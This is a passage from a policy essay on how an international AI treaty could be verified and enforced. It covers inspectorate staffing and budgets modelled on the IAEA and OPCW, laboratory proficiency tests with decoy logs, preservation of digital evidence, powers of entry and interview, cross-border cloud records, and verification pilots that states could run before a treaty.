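In the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, a state has 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to explain itself. If the council later finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. They are meant as a last resort, and a state that takes them must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

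The most dangerous part of the draft lets a state act on "credible evidence" without waiting for the council to find a violation, so a false alarm could start a war. The council reviews the action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto criticism of its own attack. If a treaty allows force, it should at least require a finding from people who don't answer to the attacker.

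Reciprocal steps are less drastic. International law lets states suspend a treaty in some circumstances after a serious breach by another party. But if a state responds to an undeclared training run by no longer declaring its own, every member loses information, including those that did nothing wrong. Delaying chip deliveries to the violator or inspecting it more often would do less damage. Members could also refer the case to the UN Security Council, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto there, so referral works only against a state that none of the five wants to protect.

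Harack and colleagues describe ways to build the consequences into the hardware. A state that keeps some of its chips in a neutral country risks losing them if it leaves the agreement. Chips could also need regular licences to keep working, and several parties could share the power to issue them. If any three of five key holders could renew a licence, no single government could cut off a rival or protect an ally. The drawback is that each state would give others a way to switch off part of its economy. Governments might accept that only if their rivals were equally exposed.

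### Why a sound finding may change nothing

Wasil's main conclusion about the nuclear and chemical agencies is that they investigate but depend on the major powers for enforcement. UN sanctions helped bring Iran into the nuclear deal that took effect in 2016, but the United States left it two years later under a new president. Russia protected Syria from harsher measures. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but Wasil found no official OPCW investigation of the allegations. Davis and colleagues add that publicly identifying an attacker has little effect if the attacker doesn't mind being identified.

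AI poses a particular difficulty because a violation may be impossible to undo. A state can hand over a chemical stockpile for destruction. It can also order a company to delete a model, but inspectors could not be sure nobody had kept a copy, and the engineers would still know how they trained it.

Suppose the joint body finds that States A and B both failed to declare the run in the sample case. State B imports its chips, so a six-month delay in deliveries would hurt it, and its government would probably register large rentals from then on. State A may be harder to punish. If it makes the chips everyone else needs, or if businesses in forty countries already depend on the company's new model, other governments can fully accept the finding and still decide that sanctions would harm their own countries more than State A.

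## What staff, laboratories and legal powers would the joint body need?

The IAEA and the OPCW give some idea of how large the joint body might have to be. In 2023, the IAEA had 848 people working on safeguards, its system of nuclear inspections, at a cost of €190 million, including €28 million from outside the regular budget. An IAEA brochure puts the core group of inspectors at over 275, and most of the safeguards staff do other jobs, such as analysing samples and satellite images. The OPCW is much smaller. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count about 100 officials who enforce the chemical weapons ban.

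The budget figures below come from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) and from the budget decision of the OPCW (2025).

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Verification staff | 848 in 2023, about a third of them inspectors | About 100 |
| Inspections | 3,136 in 2023 | 210 of industrial sites planned for 2026, and 241 for 2027 |
| Verification budget for 2026 | €171.4 million | €33.2 million |
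| Whole budget for 2026 | €442.1 million | €82.9 million |

The IAEA and the OPCW both depend on members that pay late or refuse to pay more. The IAEA's staff proposed a budget that would keep up with inflation, but members froze the budget instead, which cut €51 million from the plan for 2026 and 2027. *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026) reports an IAEA official's complaint that inspectors now have to inspect a nuclear facility after flying ten hours in economy class. At the OPCW, 32 members were behind on their dues in late 2025, and the reserve for such gaps covers less than six weeks of spending. India (2025) objected that 210 inspections a year was too few, since the OPCW had carried out 241 a year before the pandemic. A large member could weaken an AI inspectorate by paying late or refusing to pay more, without voting against it, so an AI treaty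 should make members pay at least a year in advance.

### A rough estimate for an AI inspectorate

This estimate rests on assumptions, and different ones would change it a lot:

- There are 800 declared data centres above 10 megawatts, near the middle of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.
- Inspectors visit the 100 largest six times a year and the other 700 twice.
- They make 500 more visits a year to suspected sites, smaller sites and chip warehouses.
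- Each visit takes two inspectors four days, including travel.
- Each inspector spends 50 days a year in the field, about the IAEA's average.

That makes 2,500 visits a year (100 × 6 + 700 × 2 + 500), which would require 400 inspectors (2,500 × 2 × 4 ÷ 50).

The visit rates follow the IAEA's reasoning. Its analysts estimate how long each possible route to weapons material would take a state, and its inspectors check the shorter routes more often (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025). In the sample case, a run on 40,000 chips takes 72 days to pass the limit and a run on 10,000 chips takes 289. Inspectors who visited the larger site every two months and the smaller one every six months would therefore arrive before a run passed the limit. A run on 200,000 chips could pass it in about two weeks, so a site of that size would also need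 sensors or resident inspectors.

| Function | Main work | Assumed staff |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre inspectors | Count chips, check seals and sensors, collect records | 400 |
| Chip and hardware analysts | Trace serial numbers, take devices apart to look for tampering | 60 |
| Model evaluators | Run the treaty's tests, compare models' weights | 60 |
| Cyber investigators | Follow logins, payments and resellers, maintain the database of past cases | 60 |
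| Satellite and open-source analysts | Look for undeclared sites and contradictions in declarations | 60 |
| Interviewers | Question engineers, receive whistleblowers' reports | 30 |
| Lawyers | Write requests for evidence, work out which duty a state may have broken | 30 |
| Translators | Translate contracts, messages and interviews | 40 |
| Computing and evidence staff | Run the trusted cluster and the evidence store | 60 |
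| Management, security and administration | Run the organisation and protect it | 150 |
| Total | | 950 |

The joint body would need its own translators and interpreters. In the sample case, the records could be in three languages, and a witness who has to speak through the employer's interpreter will not say much.

The IAEA spent about €224,000 per safeguards employee in 2023, including travel and equipment. At that rate, 770 of the 950 staff would cost about €172 million a year. The other 180 staff, who are hardware analysts, model evaluators and cyber investigators, would cost more. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If each specialist costs €600,000, that adds €108 million. Computers and laboratories would add another €40 million, bringing the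 total to about €320 million a year. This is nearly twice the IAEA's verification budget and about the cost of renting the chips for two runs like the one in the sample case.

Resident inspectors would raise the cost most. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. The same arrangement at the 100 largest data centres would take 3,000 people. Lowering the size limit for inspecting data centres would also be expensive, since visiting 10,000 small sites once a year would take another 1,600 inspectors. Good remote sensors would save a lot of money, but most are still experimental.

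Specialists may be harder to find than to pay for. IFP reports that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. The joint body would have to retrain people from chip design, digital forensics and computer security. It should also avoid adopting a limit like the OPCW's seven-year cap on employment, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. National institutes could lend staff, but someone who expects to return to a government job in two years may hesitate to accuse that government.

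AI systems could do much of the translation and log analysis, but the best ones belong to companies that the joint body might be investigating. The body would need to use its own computers to run a model that both sides had examined. IFP describes a version of this in which a trusted AI system reads a state's sensitive records and gives only the agreed answer, after which its memory of the records is erased.

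### How the OPCW uses laboratories in rival states

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to test any sample that inspectors send away from the site for analysis. The inspected state may keep part of the sample for its own chemists. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, four of them temporarily suspended. The list includes government laboratories in the United States, Russia, China, Iran and Britain. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the organisation does not reveal which laboratories worked on a particular case.

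Laboratories qualify and stay qualified through blind tests. One laboratory prepares samples containing chemicals it does not name to the others. Each participant receives two sets, each with a sample, a blank and a control, according to slides by Havva Atas. The blank is the same soil or water without the added chemicals, so it shows whether a laboratory is reporting chemicals that aren't there. A British scientist quoted in Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* says participants have 15 days from opening the samples to report their results.

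In the test that ended in March 2026, a South Korean laboratory prepared samples containing seven chemicals, and a Spanish one helped to mark the answers. The OPCW (2026) gave 12 of the 25 regular participants an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D. All the Chinese, Russian, Iranian, British and American laboratories that took part got an A. A Hungarian laboratory named all seven chemicals correctly but got a D because it did not supply enough data to support any of its identifications. To keep its designation, a laboratory needs three As, or two As and a B, in its latest three tests. A laboratory that makes a mistake must explain the cause before it can take the next test.

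Under this system, if a Russian and an American laboratory have passed the same test and find the same chemical, neither government can easily say that the other made up the result.

### The same system for logs and models

For AI, investigators could send identical sealed copies of a training log to laboratories in rival states. The process might work like this:

1. The joint body replaces customers' names in the log with codes and encrypts the copies.
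2. It adds decoys, which are logs whose history it already knows.
3. It sends the package to a laboratory in the accusing state, one in the accused state and one in a third country.
4. Each laboratory reports by the same deadline and supplies the data behind its answer.
5. The joint body opens the reports together. If they disagree, a fourth laboratory repeats the work.

The decoys discourage laboratories from lying. Suppose a laboratory wants to clear its own government, and the package contains one real log that shows a breach and four decoys that show similar breaches. If the laboratory can't tell them apart and falsifies one result, it has a four in five chance of falsifying a decoy's result, which the joint body would notice.

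Digital evidence has an advantage over soil samples because every laboratory can examine an identical copy. But three laboratories that run the same faulty program on the same file will all get the same wrong answer. The joint body should therefore require at least two different methods, and treat agreement between laboratories mainly as protection against dishonesty and carelessness.

Models would be harder to examine than logs, because no company would give its weights to a laboratory in a rival country. The laboratories could instead send teams to a neutral data centre, where each would run its own program on the weights and take away only the result. Decoys would also work less well than with logs, because a team may recognise a well-known model from its answers.

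Proficiency tests would be fairly cheap to run. The joint body could train pairs of small models, half of them related, and ask laboratories which pairs are related. A laboratory that guesses has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five pairs right in a five-pair test, and about a one in a million chance of getting all 20 right in a 20-pair test. Other tests could include logs with forged entries. As in the Hungarian case, a correct answer without good supporting data should not count.

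Tests of what a model can do need more care because measured capability keeps rising as evaluators use more computing, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026). A poorly equipped laboratory could therefore clear a model that a better-equipped one would fail. The joint body's trusted cluster could solve this by giving every laboratory the same amount of computing. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for developing verification tools might cost tens of millions of dollars, and puts the price of a single rack-sized system at over $3 million.

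### How to keep digital evidence intact

The OPCW's tests also cover chain of custody, because even a perfect analysis is useless if someone could have swapped the sample. Although digital files are easier to alter than soil, they are also easier to protect.

Suppose inspectors find the disk with the half-trained model in State B. They photograph it, note its serial number and connect it through a write blocker, a device that lets a computer read a disk but not change it. They copy every bit and compute a hash of the copy. State B's officials sign the record and keep a copy of it. The joint body sends the hash to every member on the same day, then seals the original disk. Analysts work only on copies, and the record shows who opened each one and why.

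A running machine is harder to preserve than one that is switched off. Its memory is lost when the power goes off, and copying that memory changes it slightly. Inspectors have to copy the most short-lived data first. They also have to write down every command they use, so that other experts can separate the inspectors' traces from the company's.

A hash can't show whether a log was altered before the hash was computed. In the sample case, inspectors arrive months after the run, which leaves plenty of time to forge a log. The treaty could remove much of this opportunity by requiring data-centre owners to send the joint body a hash of their logs every day. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so a year's hashes from one site would take up less than 12 kilobytes, and they would contain no readable log data. An owner could still falsify a log on the day itself, but would have to do so before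 knowing what investigators would ask.

The evidence store would be an obvious target. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked beside its headquarters. Demonstrators forced their way into the building in December 2021, and the OPCW is still paying for security improvements. The joint body should keep encrypted copies in several countries and divide the keys. Storage would be cheap, because a model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary disk.

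### Entry, preservation and interviews

Inspectors first need a right to enter places that a state has not declared. The IAEA's ordinary agreements give it limited access to such places, and its stronger rights come from a separate document, the additional protocol. By June 2025, 47 of the 191 states with IAEA agreements in force had no additional protocol. An AI treaty should put the right of entry in the main text so that no member can leave it out.

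The most urgent power is probably the power to order companies to preserve data. Companies routinely delete logs, and an innocent reseller in State C might erase the customer's login records before learning why they mattered. A preservation order only requires the company to keep what it has, so it should need much less proof than an order to hand the data over. State C would have to pass a law letting its officials issue one within hours of a request from the joint body. Deleting records after receiving the order should itself be a breach.

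Interviews need similar laws, since international officials can't compel anyone to answer. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq unusually strong rights, including the right to interview witnesses in private and to take them and their families abroad for interviews. Many Iraqi scientists still refused to talk without an official present, and the right to a private interview is of little use to witnesses who have to go home afterwards.

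The treaty should void any employment contract that forbids employees to speak to the joint body, make retaliation a crime, and let people report directly to the body rather than through their own government. The joint body would also need legal immunity so that no court could force it to name a source.

The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would ban some AI research. Its Article IX suggests interviews and resident auditors at high-risk organisations, as well as monitoring the jobs and whereabouts of researchers who used to work on banned topics. This monitoring might help find a secret project that needs only a few chips. But it would also put people who have done nothing wrong under surveillance by governments that may have other reasons to watch them, and it could frighten off the whistleblowers that the system needs. Regular voluntary interviews would be a better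 start.

### Records held by a foreign cloud company

Suppose the company in State A stored its job logs with a cloud provider in a fourth country. State A can order the company to produce the logs. If the company refuses, investigators will have to get them from the provider, and they will face laws written for criminal cases.

The main treaty is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001, which has about 80 members, including the United States but not China or Russia. Members must be able to order the quick preservation of computer data, and must have it preserved for at least 60 days when another member requests this. Handing over the data is a separate, often slow procedure. A second protocol, opened for signature in 2022, would let authorities ask a foreign provider directly for a subscriber's identity. It needs five ratifications to take effect.

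The UN General Assembly adopted a wider Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. More than 60 states, including China and Russia, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not sign at the ceremony. It takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it. Members would help one another collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

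Both conventions deal with crimes rather than treaty breaches, and neither gives an international inspectorate any rights. An AI treaty could still use them by requiring every member to make a large undeclared training run a crime with a maximum sentence of four years or more. A prosecutor in State A could then request the logs from the fourth country and pass them to the joint body. But State A's government would have to want the case to succeed, and the prosecutor would usually need the fourth country's permission to share the logs.

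National laws may also conflict. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data from providers under US jurisdiction wherever the data is stored. China's Data Security Law forbids handing data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. A provider that operates in both countries could break one law by obeying the other. Treaty members should therefore agree in advance that a request from the joint body counts as official approval for a short list of records, such as customer identities, rental dates, payments and job logs.

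### What already exists

Several governments already employ people who test frontier models. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) describes a network that the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched in May 2024. Its initial members were the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in a joint pilot. Later joint exercises covered AI agents and more languages.

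These exercises are like proficiency tests in that several institutes examine the same model and compare results. But no one knows the right answer, and an institute does not lose its status for a poor result. The Paris Peace Forum notes that the field still has no agreed standard for adequate evidence, which makes results hard to compare or verify. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is not a member of the network.

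The institutes also differ in what they may share. The Paris Peace Forum reports that the American institute has assessed dozens of models, some in classified settings. Germany approved a new AI security institute only in June 2026. Access to the most capable models still depends largely on companies' voluntary cooperation, though a few jurisdictions are starting to require it.

The Paris Peace Forum's Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC) gathers evidence on how attackers misuse AI, or could, and tries to direct research money to the gaps. It consulted researchers and funders in ten countries. INTAiC could help the joint body with common definitions and incident reports, but it has no mandate to inspect anyone and does not deal with undeclared training runs.

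The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that Australia should contribute to verification because it has no frontier AI company to protect. Australia also has relevant experience, since it hosts 21 stations of the network that detects nuclear tests and has a government office in Canberra that handles nuclear and chemical verification. The article proposes a national research programme and voluntary trials in some of Australia's 160 data centres, rather than offering Canberra as the joint body's headquarters. That seems about right, because Australia is a close ally of the United States, as the article acknowledges, and China would be unlikely to accept it as a neutral host. Sensors that work in an Australian data centre would still be useful to everyone, provided that Chinese engineers could examine them.

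### What states could build before a treaty

A verification system can be built and used before its treaty takes effect. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty has never taken effect, yet a preparatory commission has built most of its monitoring network, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues put at 337 facilities. Governments have been able to use the network's data for decades.

Rival scientists can also test methods together. Panda and McKeon propose an exchange of verification experts for AI. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured the force of a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it took effect only in 1990, after they agreed on how to check it. For AI, American and Chinese engineers could each attach their own sensors to a small cluster that the other side runs. The hosts would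 secretly train a model in some weeks and not in others, and the visitors would have to identify the weeks when training took place.

IFP suggests something similar as a contest. Each team would get a cluster of less than a megawatt and agree to limits on its use. It could win prizes by breaking the limits without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken them. National institutes could enter, so the contest could produce the realistic error rates that verification research lacks. IFP would have a US public-private consortium run the contest, lend out test hardware and build a pilot data centre that outsiders can verify. Other countries should join the design work early, because a sensor that only Americans had designed and attacked would probably have to go through the process again before China trusted it.

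Proficiency tests are the cheapest place to start. A few institutes could take turns preparing models and logs with known histories, and pairing experienced laboratories with newer ones, as the OPCW does, would help more countries take part. Within a few years, a future joint body would have a list of laboratories with published test records, including some in countries that distrust each other.

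Governments could also pass laws on their own that require data centres to keep rental and job records for several years, let officials freeze those records quickly, and protect employees who report a hidden run. In the sample case, the reseller's customer records would then have been kept, and State C could legally obtain them before the first inspector arrived.
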